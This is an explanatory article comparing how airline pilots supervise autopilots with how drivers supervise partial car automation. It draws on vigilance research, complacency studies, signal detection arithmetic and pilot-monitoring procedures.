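# Airline Autopilot Monitoring and the Supervision of Driving Automation

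## Airline autopilots, driver assistance and why they are compared

Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising automation that controls the aircraft's path and speed. Since the mid-2010s, carmakers have sold systems that give ordinary drivers a similar role. The car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches it and stays responsible for the result. Psychologists, engineers and at least one manufacturer have compared the two jobs, some to reassure the public and others to warn it. Aviation has decades more practice at this kind of supervision and a very good safety record, so its methods are an obvious source of ideas for cars.

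### What the automation does in an airliner

Three systems work together to fly an airliner automatically. The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail, and the autothrottle sets engine thrust. The flight management system, a computer, stores the route as a series of waypoints, the positions the aircraft should pass over, and supplies targets to the other two. The *Advanced Avionics Handbook*, published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists an autopilot's usual tasks as holding an altitude, climbing or descending to a new one, turning to a heading and keeping it, intercepting a course, following the programmed waypoints, and flying the approach to a runway.

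The division of work between the autopilot and autothrottle changes during a flight. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.2* (2000), either one can hold airspeed. If the throttles stay at a fixed thrust, the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. If the autothrottle holds the speed, the autopilot can hold an altitude or a rate of descent, or follow the radio beam down to the runway. A pilot who supervises these systems therefore has to keep track of what each one is controlling.

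Airline autopilots follow targets that the crew selected and do not detect obstacles. An ordinary autopilot will hold its selected altitude even if the aircraft is heading into a mountainside. Instead, air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, crews choose a way around storms, and separate devices warn of terrain and traffic. Wiener and Curry (1980) reported in *Flight-Deck Automation* that crashes into terrain dropped dramatically after the US Congress mandated ground proximity warnings in 1974, even though pilots complained about the false alarms.

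### What it does in a car

Partial automation combines steering that keeps the car in its lane with cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes it as Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A partial automation system approved under UN Regulation 171 is called a driver control assistance system (DCAS). The driver has to watch the road throughout, judge whether the system is working adequately, and step in if it isn't, without waiting for a warning. Tesla, for example, says its Autosteer feature is designed for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic, and advises against using it where the markings are faded or the bends are very sharp.

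Conditional automation, or Level 3, drives the car in set conditions. The driver may look away but must take over when the system asks. This one step on the scale changes the human's task from finding the system's errors to responding to its requests. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, object that such levels describe only what the machine can do and leave out how person and machine work together. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins made a related criticism in Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits* (2016), saying that numbered levels encourage people to see steps along a single path. The same article shows how easily the labels are misapplied, since it places Tesla's Model S at level 3 of an older US government scale even though the driver had to pay attention all the time.

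Driver assistance also differs from an airline autopilot in what it has to detect. An autopilot compares measured altitude, heading and speed with chosen values, whereas a car's software has to find lane edges and other road users in a cluttered scene, and it can miss one without any warning. In the 2016 crash that killed Joshua Brown, Tesla's system failed to recognise a tractor-trailer turning across the car's path, and Brown did not brake either, according to Scientific American. Pilots can check their automation against numbers they selected, but drivers have to check theirs against the road, with only a partial view of what the software has detected.

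Ford and General Motors already sell partial automation that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways, but drivers must keep watching the road. According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla keeps its state licence to sell cars with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", a name it adopted to make clear that a driver must supervise.

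### Two kinds of supervisor

An airliner has two licensed pilots, whom an airline employs, trains and checks. At any moment one is the "pilot flying" and the other is the "pilot monitoring", who is assigned to watch the flight path and the first pilot's actions. A pilot who also owns a Tesla told InsideEVs that aircraft manuals run to thousands of pages and that pilots must satisfy an evaluator before using the autopilot with passengers aboard.

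The driver is often alone, holds an ordinary licence and has usually had no instruction in the system beyond what came with the car. The driver's motive also differs from the pilot's. Hutchins doubted that anyone would buy a partly automated car in order to monitor it. He predicted, without measuring it, that people would buy one to do more of the eating, phoning and fiddling they already do at the wheel. An airline does not have the same worry, because it pays its pilots to monitor.

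Private pilots who fly alone are a closer match to drivers than airline crews are. They have no colleague in the next seat and no employer's procedures, and they often fly for their own convenience. According to Green Car Reports' *Tesla Autopilot*, the simplest autopilots typical of small private planes only keep the wings level, most can hold a heading, and some hold altitude or track a radio beacon. Much more capable systems have since reached light aircraft such as the single-engine Cessna Skyhawk, according to the magazine Flying, while autothrottles remain largely a feature of airliners and expensive jets. So private pilots typically still set the power by hand, whereas partial automation takes over the equivalent task from the driver. Unlike drivers, private pilots also have a pilot's training and, most of the time, a lot of empty air around them. Even so, we could probably learn more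 about drivers from their record than from the airlines' record, though nearly everyone who has drawn the comparison has reasoned from airline crews.

### Warnings from the cockpit and the control room

Researchers worried about how people supervise automation before modern driver assistance existed. In 1980 Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA asked whether cockpit automation had already gone too far. They distinguished automating control, where the pilot monitors the computer, from automating monitoring, where the computer monitors the pilot. A designer can do either without the other, but a modern car with lane-keeping and a driver-facing camera does both.

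Wiener and Curry worried that autopilots tend to fail "gracefully", so smoothly that a crew may not notice. One Boeing 707 was cruising over the Atlantic at 36,000 feet when its autopilot disengaged, and it lost 30,000 feet in a spiral before the crew recovered. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami was busy with a landing-gear light at 2,000 feet, did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and flew into the Everglades despite an altitude chime. Such cases show that trained crews can miss a silent failure, but they are little help in estimating how often this happens, because nobody counts the uneventful flights on which somebody was watching. Wiener and Curry also heard from training staff that pilots who relied on automation lost manual skill, but acknowledged that they knew of no accident report that had blamed such a loss.

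The argument that later writers cite most came from outside aviation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of duties that the designer could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

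Taking over is hard for someone who has only been watching. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-experienced operator may overcorrect like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who must take over at once has minimal information. The operator also has to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

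Monitoring is no easier, and Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The source therefore needs an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. The plant also uses a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person would, so the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the largest investment in operator training.

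Her remedies depended on how a process can fail. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the automation should shut the process down. An aircraft in the air cannot stop, so someone or something has to stabilise it. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

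These points apply rather well to cars, with two qualifications. The half-hour limit is too absolute, since vigilance experiments show that detection declines over time but does not stop. The point about unchecked decisions also loses some force, because a driver who is looking ahead can see whether the car is in its lane without reconstructing the software's reasoning. The fading of skill may even turn out worse for drivers, because people who learn in automated cars will lack the years of manual driving that today's drivers have.

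### From the cockpit to the road

Research on the human side of driving automation began in the early 1990s and drew its first lessons from aviation, according to the editorial *Driving Automation and Autonomy*. In an early paper, *From Fly-by-Wire to Drive-by-Wire* (1996), Stanton and Marsden explicitly used the cockpit as a model for the automated car. Based on aviation's experience, they predicted four problems: benefits that fall short of what designers promised, unreliable equipment, loss of skill, and designs that induce errors. For example, drivers would use intelligent cruise control away from motorways, outside its design limits, or would believe the system was in one mode when it was in another.

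One of Stanton and Marsden's aviation cases illustrates Bainbridge's general point that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. In 1985 (they give the date as 1989), a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet, and the autopilot masked the growing loss of control until the aircraft fell to 9,500 feet. But Stanton and Marsden also saw limits to aviation as a model for cars. They argued that automation was an operational necessity in aviation but an optional extra in a car, and they found little evidence that drivers are overloaded except in rare circumstances. For most driving tasks they preferred what they called co-operative automation, in which the system steers or brakes only if the driver does not, and the driver can override it.

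Tesla used the same comparison to promote its system. In an October 2014 post, which eMove360 reprinted, the company said it called the system Autopilot because it resembled the systems pilots use "when conditions are clear". A year later, in a post that GPS World quoted, Tesla repeated the comparison and added that the driver remained responsible. In 2016, Tesla's *Master Plan, Part Deux* argued that disabling Autopilot would make no more sense than disabling the autopilot in aircraft.

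The comparison is right that both systems need a supervisor, but the phrase about clear conditions is odd because aircraft autopilots are especially useful when the pilot cannot see out. Small planes that fly in cloud typically carry at least a heading-hold autopilot, as Green Car Reports notes, because a pilot who cannot see the horizon easily loses track of which way is up. A car with partial automation needs a driver who can see out.

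The safety claim in the 2016 plan was also weaker than it looked. Tesla compared the US average of one death per 89 million miles with Autopilot's mileage, which would soon pass twice that distance. At the US rate, twice 89 million miles would result in two deaths on average, but one or none about 40% of the time by chance alone. The US figure also includes driving on town streets and in old cars.

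California eventually ruled that "Autopilot" was a misleading name for driver assistance, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The case also covered a marketing line about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using the name in its marketing in the state.

The best-known reply to the idea that experience in aviation supports partially automated cars comes from three researchers who know both fields, Norman, Hutchins and the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner. In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, a web page announcing their article of the same name, Norman (2016) argues that the danger is greatest when automation does most of the driving but not all of it. He reasons that driving rarely goes badly wrong. Americans drove almost 3 trillion miles in 2014 with roughly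 one death per 100 million miles, which still came to more than 33,000 deaths. A supervising driver will therefore find, trip after trip, that the car needs no help. People are bad at staying alert when they have nothing to do, so partial automation gives them a false sense of security, and they cannot reliably be ready to take over, even if rules require it. Norman adds that pilots have far more training than drivers, and that altitude gives them more time to respond. Casner and Hutchins (2019) later worked toward minimum training standards for drivers of these cars in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*

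The article contained a serious error, which its authors corrected in September 2016. They had written that crew and automation fought for control of an Airbus A320 that crashed at an air show in Habsheim, France, in 1988, and that the automation flew it into trees. John Lauber, a former member of the US National Transportation Safety Board and a retired Airbus safety executive, pointed them to the accident report. By his account, the captain deliberately departed from his own briefed plan and flew so low and with so little energy that the aircraft could not clear the trees. Norman admitted that they had repeated rumours without rereading the report, but maintained that the article's conclusions stood. That seems right, because the argument depends on how people attend to things that seldom fail, and Habsheim was never evidence for that. However, the crash can't be used as an example of automation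 overpowering its crew.

Neither side's use of the comparison settles much by itself. Tesla invokes aviation's reputation, but its cars lack aviation's crews and training. The critics explain why supervision should fail, but not why airlines manage it as well as they do. Airlines support the autopilot with a second pilot, fixed procedures, recurrent training, spare time, and an authority that investigates when things go wrong. It remains to be determined which of these make supervision effective, and which can exist in a car with one person in it.

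## Why attention fades when automation works well

The half-hour limit that Bainbridge put on visual attention comes from research that began in the Second World War. British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that might be German submarines. According to the National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they were well trained and had obvious reasons to do well, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

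### The clock test

Mackworth built a laboratory task about as dull as watching a radar screen. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face in equal steps, one each second, and participants had to report its occasional double steps. In *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, Shalev gives the rate as 12 double steps in 20 minutes, so only 1% of the pointer's movements called for a response. Participants watched for two hours, one hour, or two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

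Detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session, then more slowly. Many later experiments found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Typically the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, detections fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two from around 70% to slightly over 50%. Even fresh observers therefore missed about 15% to 30% of signals, which matters as much for safety as the decline.

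A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone call after an hour, encouraging participants to try harder, also restored it for a time, although waiting for the call had made their performance worse overall. Telling other participants to expect more signals once a supposed aircraft entered a danger zone had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* attributes the improvement after the call to the interruption rather than the encouragement.

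It is less clear how closely the clock resembles a cockpit or a road. Elliott, an early critic, pointed out that close simulations of radar and sonar search had never produced a decline of this shape. Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch for several hours and found little or no decline, though participants missed signals throughout. Jerison, however, found that when people watched three displays at once, the decline started with the first signal. Supervising a car or an aircraft is more varied than watching a pointer, so a supervisor's attention may not decline steadily over half an hour. The evidence better supports expecting a supervisor to miss some rare events at any point in a trip.

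Practice can prevent the decline in some tasks. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider (1981), people who practised for several hundred trials, until detection became automatic, kept up their performance for the whole session. Drivers are unlikely to get such practice because automation failures are rare and don't look alike.

### Why rare failures are easy to miss

A person can miss a signal because it is too hard to distinguish from the background, or because the evidence seems too weak to act on. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence when a signal is present and when it is absent, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion is the amount of evidence a person requires before responding. A stricter criterion produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

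Suppose that a driver supervising partial automation forms an impression, at each look, of how wrong the car's behaviour seems. When the system is working, these impressions average 0 on some scale, and when it is failing they average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Sensitivity is therefore 2. If the system is failing at a share *p* of looks, and the driver wants to make as few errors as possible of either kind, the best criterion is

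c = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / p)

and the driver should intervene only when the impression exceeds c. The normal distribution then gives these results:

| Share of looks at which the system is failing | Best criterion | Failures caught | False alarms per 1,000 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 79 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 16 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.5 |

The driver sees equally well in all three rows, but the system fails at a different rate in each. A driver who adjusts sensibly to a 1% failure rate will miss nine out of ten failures.

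A missed failure may be much worse than a needless touch of the brake. If the driver counts a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at a 1% failure rate returns to about 1, and the driver again catches 84% of failures. But the driver also makes about 158 false alarms per 1,000 looks, or roughly 19 for every failure caught. Few people are likely to drive like that for long. The example exaggerates the problem for obvious failures, such as a car drifting out of its lane, where sensitivity would be much higher than 2. Mackworth's double steps were about as rare as the failures in the last row, and his participants still caught most of them.

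Experiments have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk varied from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were rarer, people reported a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms. People became less willing to report a target as the session went on, especially when targets were rare, but their ability to distinguish targets from other rows did not change.

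Researchers still disagree about how much of the vigilance decrement this explains. See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963 that people may also stop looking or start thinking about something else. Such lapses are hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes recent attempts to separate all three. One study found that each contributed, but later studies with the same method found robust effects only for the criterion and for lapses.

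The distinction matters for drivers because the two problems need different remedies. A more noticeable failure would get a response from a driver who is watching the road but whose criterion for responding is too strict, while a driver who is reading a message would miss it however noticeable it was.

### Complacency

The clock test involved no automation, but in the early 1990s Raja Parasuraman and others at the Catholic University of America tested what happens when people have to check a machine that monitors for them. For *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 adults three simultaneous tasks in a simplified flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while an automated system monitored four gauges and corrected any that went out of range.

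There were 16 gauge faults every ten minutes. When the automation missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key. For half the participants, the automation was equally reliable throughout, catching 14 of the 16 faults for some and 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between catching 14 and catching 9 every ten minutes. Everyone knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

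Participants with varying automation were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with constant automation caught far fewer and did not improve much over the sessions. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. The constant group then improved, but still did worse than the varying group.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants in all. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. But when watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both cases. Automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, therefore seems to depend on having something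 else to do.

In these experiments, how well people monitored the automation depended on whether its performance changed over time. Among participants with constant automation, those whose system caught 9 faults did no better than those whose system caught 14. The experiments are often cited as proof that more reliable automation makes people less careful, but they don't quite show that. Even the better system failed about once every five minutes, which would be intolerable in a product. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could still limit performance when reliability is between 99% and 100%, but the experiment did not test systems near that range.

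Neither experiment shows whether professionals would do better. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs in experts as well as beginners when several tasks compete for attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also examined automation bias, the tendency to follow a decision aid's wrong advice or overlook a problem it fails to mention. They concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent this bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Airline training involves more than simple practice, so better training could still reduce complacency. But the finding makes it less likely that drivers will learn to supervise well just by using the system for long enough.

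Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that lapses in attention are inevitable, even among military personnel and experienced meditators. Their paper is a theoretical commentary, not a new experiment, but the examples are well chosen, since meditators specifically practise sustaining attention.

### What pilots do with the spare attention

Airline pilots are a good test of whether expertise keeps attention from fading, because they are selected, trained and paid to monitor. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler (2014) had 18 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator at different levels of automation, and asked them from time to time what they were thinking about.

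With more automation, the share of pilots' thoughts about the immediate task fell from 50% to 27%, and the share about the broader flight, such as planning ahead, rose from 29% to 56%, as the designers of cockpit automation would have hoped. But when the flight was going to plan, 21% of pilots' thoughts were unrelated to it, compared with 7% when things were going badly. The figure reached 25% when pilots were not interacting with the automation. The pilots were reporting their own thoughts and knew that an experimenter would soon ask again, so the share may well be higher on an ordinary flight.

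A second study by the same pair, *Vigilance Impossible* (2015), looked at how well airline pilots carried out routine monitoring duties. Their performance did not decline over long periods, unlike that of people watching Mackworth's clock. Interruptions from other cockpit tasks caused them to miss things. When nothing interrupted them, their minds wandered a great deal. They often managed to limit this to moments when it would do no harm, but when no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things.

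Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 experienced 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight with several difficult automation events. The pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude much more than the small text labels that show which mode the automation is in. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes that the automation made by itself. Some pilots looked at a label without working out what it implied for the aircraft's path. Inattention does not explain all of these failures, because poor displays and gaps in the pilots' understanding of the modes also contributed.

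The best-known case is Northwest Airlines Flight 188. In October 2009, the Airbus A320 was carrying 144 passengers from San Diego to Minneapolis when it flew more than 100 miles past its destination at 37,000 feet. The crew had not spoken to air traffic control for over an hour. Both pilots had their laptops out and were discussing a new crew scheduling system. They noticed where they were only when a flight attendant called to ask about the arrival time. They then turned back and landed safely.

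The two pilots had roughly 30,000 hours of combined flying experience. They had stopped monitoring altogether and turned to something more interesting, so their lapse had little to do with tired eyes or a strict response criterion. One flight can't establish how often this happens, but it shows how long such a lapse can last when the automation is working perfectly, and how forgiving cruise flight can be.

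*Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit*, a set of NASA slides, calls monitoring the field's hardest and most persistent problem. The slides describe the approach at the time as "catch as catch can", with little training in how to monitor. They attribute much of aviation's safety to other things, including procedures, redundancy, wide tolerances and luck. If that is right, the safety record does not show that pilots have overcome the limits of their attention.

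### What drivers do

In an early driving-simulator study, Carsten and colleagues (2012) let drivers choose freely between watching the road and various entertainment and grooming tasks. Drivers did more of these tasks when the car controlled either its steering or its speed, and still more when it controlled both. Automating steering and automating speed also had quite different effects on attention to the road, and the researchers could not explain the difference from existing theory. The drivers faced no real danger, so the study is more informative about the direction of these effects than about their size.

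Field studies since then suggest that drivers disengage more as they gain experience with automation. Reagan and colleagues (2021), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, lent cars to 20 drivers for four weeks. Ten of them had a Volvo S90 with partial automation. By the end of the month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using it, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The group was very small, and a driver with both hands off the wheel may still be watching the road.

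Dunn and colleagues (2019), at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, compared two sets of recordings from ordinary driving. Owners who were used to their cars' driver assistance were nearly twice as likely to be distracted when it was on as when it was off, but people who had borrowed a car for a few weeks were less distracted with the systems on. Familiarity is the natural explanation, although owners and borrowers may differ in other ways, and people may be more careful in a borrowed research car.

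Eye movements are a more direct measure of attention. Morando and colleagues (2021) examined 290 occasions when Tesla drivers switched off Autopilot and took over. The drivers looked at the road less, and at things unrelated to driving more, before the switch than after it. Differences between drivers can't explain this, because the same people were driving before and after. However, drivers may choose to take over just when the road starts to demand more attention, which could also explain the result.

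The evidence is mixed. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) recorded the brain activity of 23 people on a test track. Each person spent 17 minutes driving manually, 17 supervising partial automation and 17 in conditional automation. Conditional automation made people sleepier than manual driving and lowered their mental workload, but partial automation did not differ from manual driving on any of these measures. Stapel and colleagues (2019) found that monitoring automation took more mental effort than driving, although drivers felt they were working less.

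These results are compatible with the field studies. None of Figalová's participants had used an automated car before, they had just heard that they must supervise constantly, and each ride was short. A new user who takes the instruction seriously can evidently supervise for a quarter of an hour, but may find it hard work. After some weeks without trouble, the driver follows the instruction less closely. Repeated attention warnings can change this behaviour too, so a driver's habits also depend on how much inattention the car allows.

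### Whether looking away is a mistake

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers use the word "complacency". A person with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously and has to sample them. It makes sense to look less often at a source that rarely needs attention. Anyone who samples will sometimes miss an event, even with the best possible strategy, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher would have to show that the person looked less often than an ideal observer would.

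This criticism is fair to make of the experiments from the early 1990s, which counted detections but did not compare people's monitoring with an ideal. It also fits the pilots who let their minds wander when it was harmless. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* later provided an ideal strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task. That strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so reliability alone would not have justified looking less. This result depends on the penalties the model assigns, and there is no agreed set of penalties for driving.

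Still, the objection is less reassuring for drivers than for pilots. A sampling rate that suits the average risk may fail when a hazard develops between two looks. Suppose a driver watches the road 40% of the time, and a hazard becomes visible four seconds before it is too late to act. If the driver looks away for three seconds and back for two, there will always be at least a second left to act when the driver looks up. If the driver looks away for six seconds and back for four, the average is the same, but the driver will look up too late to act on any hazard that appeared in the first two seconds of looking away. That is two seconds in every ten, or 20% of such hazards. At 70 miles per hour, the car travels almost 190 metres in those six seconds.

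If the hazard instead takes 30 seconds to become serious, as a slow drift from altitude in cruise might, both patterns will catch it every time. The length of the longest look away, compared with the speed of the hazard, matters more than the average. (The example assumes that a driver who looks up understands the scene and reacts at once, which is generous.)

Rational sampling also requires a reasonable estimate of how often the system fails, which is hard to get from personal experience when failures are rare. If dangerous failures occurred at random, once every 20,000 miles on average, about 60% of drivers would meet none in their first 10,000 miles. From that experience, they couldn't tell their system from one that failed once in a million miles. They could reduce their monitoring in good faith and still look away for far too long.

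*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) sorted the recommendations in influential studies of human supervision from several fields. Fewer than about 5% of the studies proposed avoiding the human supervisory role altogether. Around half proposed reducing the amount of supervision, and a similar share proposed selecting, training or rewarding people to supervise better. About 70% or more proposed supporting the supervisor's understanding of the system, or making better use of information from the task and its surroundings.

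## The second pilot as a check on the first

Even experts miss rare events and let their minds wander, so airlines use a second pilot, called the pilot monitoring, to catch what the pilot flying misses.

### Pilot flying and pilot monitoring

Captains and first officers usually take turns flying, so the captain is often the one monitoring. Under the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document for airlines, the pilot flying is still controlling the aircraft when the autopilot is on. The other pilot has to know the aircraft's actual and intended paths and be ready to step in and fly by hand. A driver using partial automation is therefore like a pilot flying with the autopilot on and nobody in the other seat.

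Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". In 2003 the FAA began promoting the term "pilot monitoring" instead. *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-4*, from a committee that advises the FAA on training, explains that it makes more sense to name pilots for what they do than for what they don't do. The change also responded to a run of incidents and accidents in which poor monitoring played a large part.

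A group from airlines, manufacturers, unions and government wrote the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014). The group preferred the new name, "pilot monitoring", but still found it misleading because it suggests that the pilot flying does not need to monitor. They liked none of the alternatives they considered, such as "pilot A" and "pilot B", so they rewrote the job descriptions instead. One major airline's description had told the pilot monitoring to ensure that the other pilot flew safely, but had not mentioned the flight path. The group's version makes watching the flight path the pilot monitoring's first duty, ahead of the radio and the aircraft's systems, and requires the pilot flying to monitor it too. The guide also says that the changes airlines had made since 2003, including the new name, had not been enough.

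### One heading change, step by step

Suppose that an air traffic controller tells a crew to turn to a heading of 240 degrees while the autopilot is on. The guide divides the work as follows:

| Step | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listens to the radio | Reads the instruction back to the controller |
| 2 | Acknowledges the instruction to the other pilot | Does the same |
| 3 | Turns a knob to select 240 | |
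| 4 | Checks the selected heading on the display | Checks it too |
| 5 | Selects the autopilot's heading mode | |
| 6 | Checks the label that shows the active mode | Checks it too |
| 7 | (The autopilot turns the aircraft) | |
| 8 | Checks on the instruments that the aircraft is turning as intended | Checks this too |

The pilot flying makes only two inputs, and each pilot then makes three checks. The checks catch different errors. The first two steps should reveal a misheard number while the controller is still listening. The fourth step catches a slip of the hand. The sixth catches a subtler error: the crew has selected 240, but the autopilot is still following its programmed route and will not act on the selection. The 747 pilots in the eye-tracking study often failed to check the kind of label read in this step. The last step would reveal a fault in the autopilot itself.

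When the pilot flying steers by hand, the pilot monitoring turns the knob and selects the mode, and the pilot flying checks those settings. So each pilot sometimes checks the other's work.

If the aircraft does something else, whoever notices should say so. A pilot flying who has let the speed drop might say, "I'm 10 knots slow, correcting," so the other pilot knows the problem is being dealt with. Otherwise the pilot monitoring should speak up, and the airline mentioned above requires this even if the pilot is unsure whether something is wrong. If speaking has no effect, the pilot monitoring has to intervene. The FAA committee wants pilots to practise this, including how assertive to be.

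The pilot monitoring can speak up even when unsure, because a false alarm takes only a sentence and a glance at an instrument to resolve. In the terms of signal detection theory, the pilot can use a lenient criterion. A lone driver who acts on a vague suspicion has to brake or steer, perhaps with another car close behind. A crew can therefore respond to weaker evidence than a lone supervisor can.

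Two pilots can also take turns looking away. The guide suggests that a pilot who needs to read a chart should say "I'm going head-down" beforehand and "I'm back with you now" afterwards, so that the other pilot knows to watch the aircraft more closely in between. A lone driver has nobody else to watch the road while they look at the navigation screen.

### Getting a junior pilot to challenge a senior one

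The second pilot can't act as a check on the first if they notice an error and keep quiet. Airlines developed crew resource management partly to deal with this problem. Shively, Lachter and colleagues trace its origins to a series of accidents, some 40 years before they wrote, in which investigators found the crew at fault. It is meant to ensure that teams use everything their members know, which in a cockpit often means getting a first officer to correct a captain.

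Part of the method is to make corrections less awkward before anyone needs one. In one of the guide's examples, the pilot flying says where the descent should begin and asks for a reminder if the aircraft looks likely to pass that point. A first officer who then speaks up is doing what the captain asked, which is much easier than volunteering a criticism. The guide also recommends thanking the other pilot for a correction, even if only with "Good catch, thanks".

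The training does not always work. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed 169 accidents involving major airlines that federal investigators had reported on from 1983 through 1995. It judged that pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them, and that in about 15 accidents the pilots had not used crew resource management correctly. In one of these, at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994, the wind suddenly changed direction and the captain gave the first officer a wrong order. The first officer did not question it, and 37 people died. These figures don't show how many accidents the training prevented, because they leave out flights on which a first officer spoke up in time to avoid one.

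Besides deference, uncertainty about a problem can keep a pilot silent. IFALPA's *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring* (2024), a leaflet from the international federation of pilots' associations, describes an approach in icy weather with a tailwind, in which the aircraft was not slowing down as usual. The pilot monitoring was concerned but spoke too late because he or she was still trying to understand the problem, and the crew had to abandon the approach. A habit of reporting concerns before understanding them might have helped this pilot more than greater courage.

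### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose that 1,000 errors occur over many flights, and that each pilot, working alone, would miss 10% of them. The first pilot misses 100. If the second pilot's misses are independent of the first's, the second pilot also misses 10% of those 100, and both pilots miss 10 errors, or 1% of the total. If the second pilot instead misses half of what the first pilot missed, both miss 50 errors, or 5%. In general,

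share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

The fivefold difference between the crews depends entirely on whether the two pilots in a crew tend to miss the same things. Testing each pilot separately would not reveal it, because the second pilot can have the same overall miss rate of 10% in both cases.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, does a similar calculation for people who each find 70% of faults. Two of them would find 91% if they worked independently, but Cymek points out that people rarely work independently when they know they are backing each other up. They may also try less hard than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. If each of our two pilots relaxed enough to miss 30% of errors instead of 10%, the pair would miss 9% even if they worked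 independently, which is hardly better than the 10% one careful pilot would miss.

Pilots in the same cockpit can miss the same things because they see the same displays, heard the same briefing and may both have slept badly. A pilot can also mistake watching the other pilot work for checking that work. The Flight Safety Foundation's guide quotes reports on an Airbus A320 flight in July 2013. After a change of runway, the first officer re-entered the takeoff data and accidentally changed the flap setting from 3 to 1. With a hand on the flap lever, the captain asked about the setting. The first officer glanced at the data and confirmed the wrong number, and they took off with that setting. The captain wrote afterwards: "I had simply watched the data being loaded, thinking that I was verifying it".

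The second pilot should be most useful for catching the first pilot's slips, because someone who has just selected the wrong number usually believes it is right. The second pilot should help less with an error by the automation, which neither pilot made. Both are relying on the same system to be correct, and whatever hides the error from one is likely to hide it from the other.

### What accidents and routine flights show

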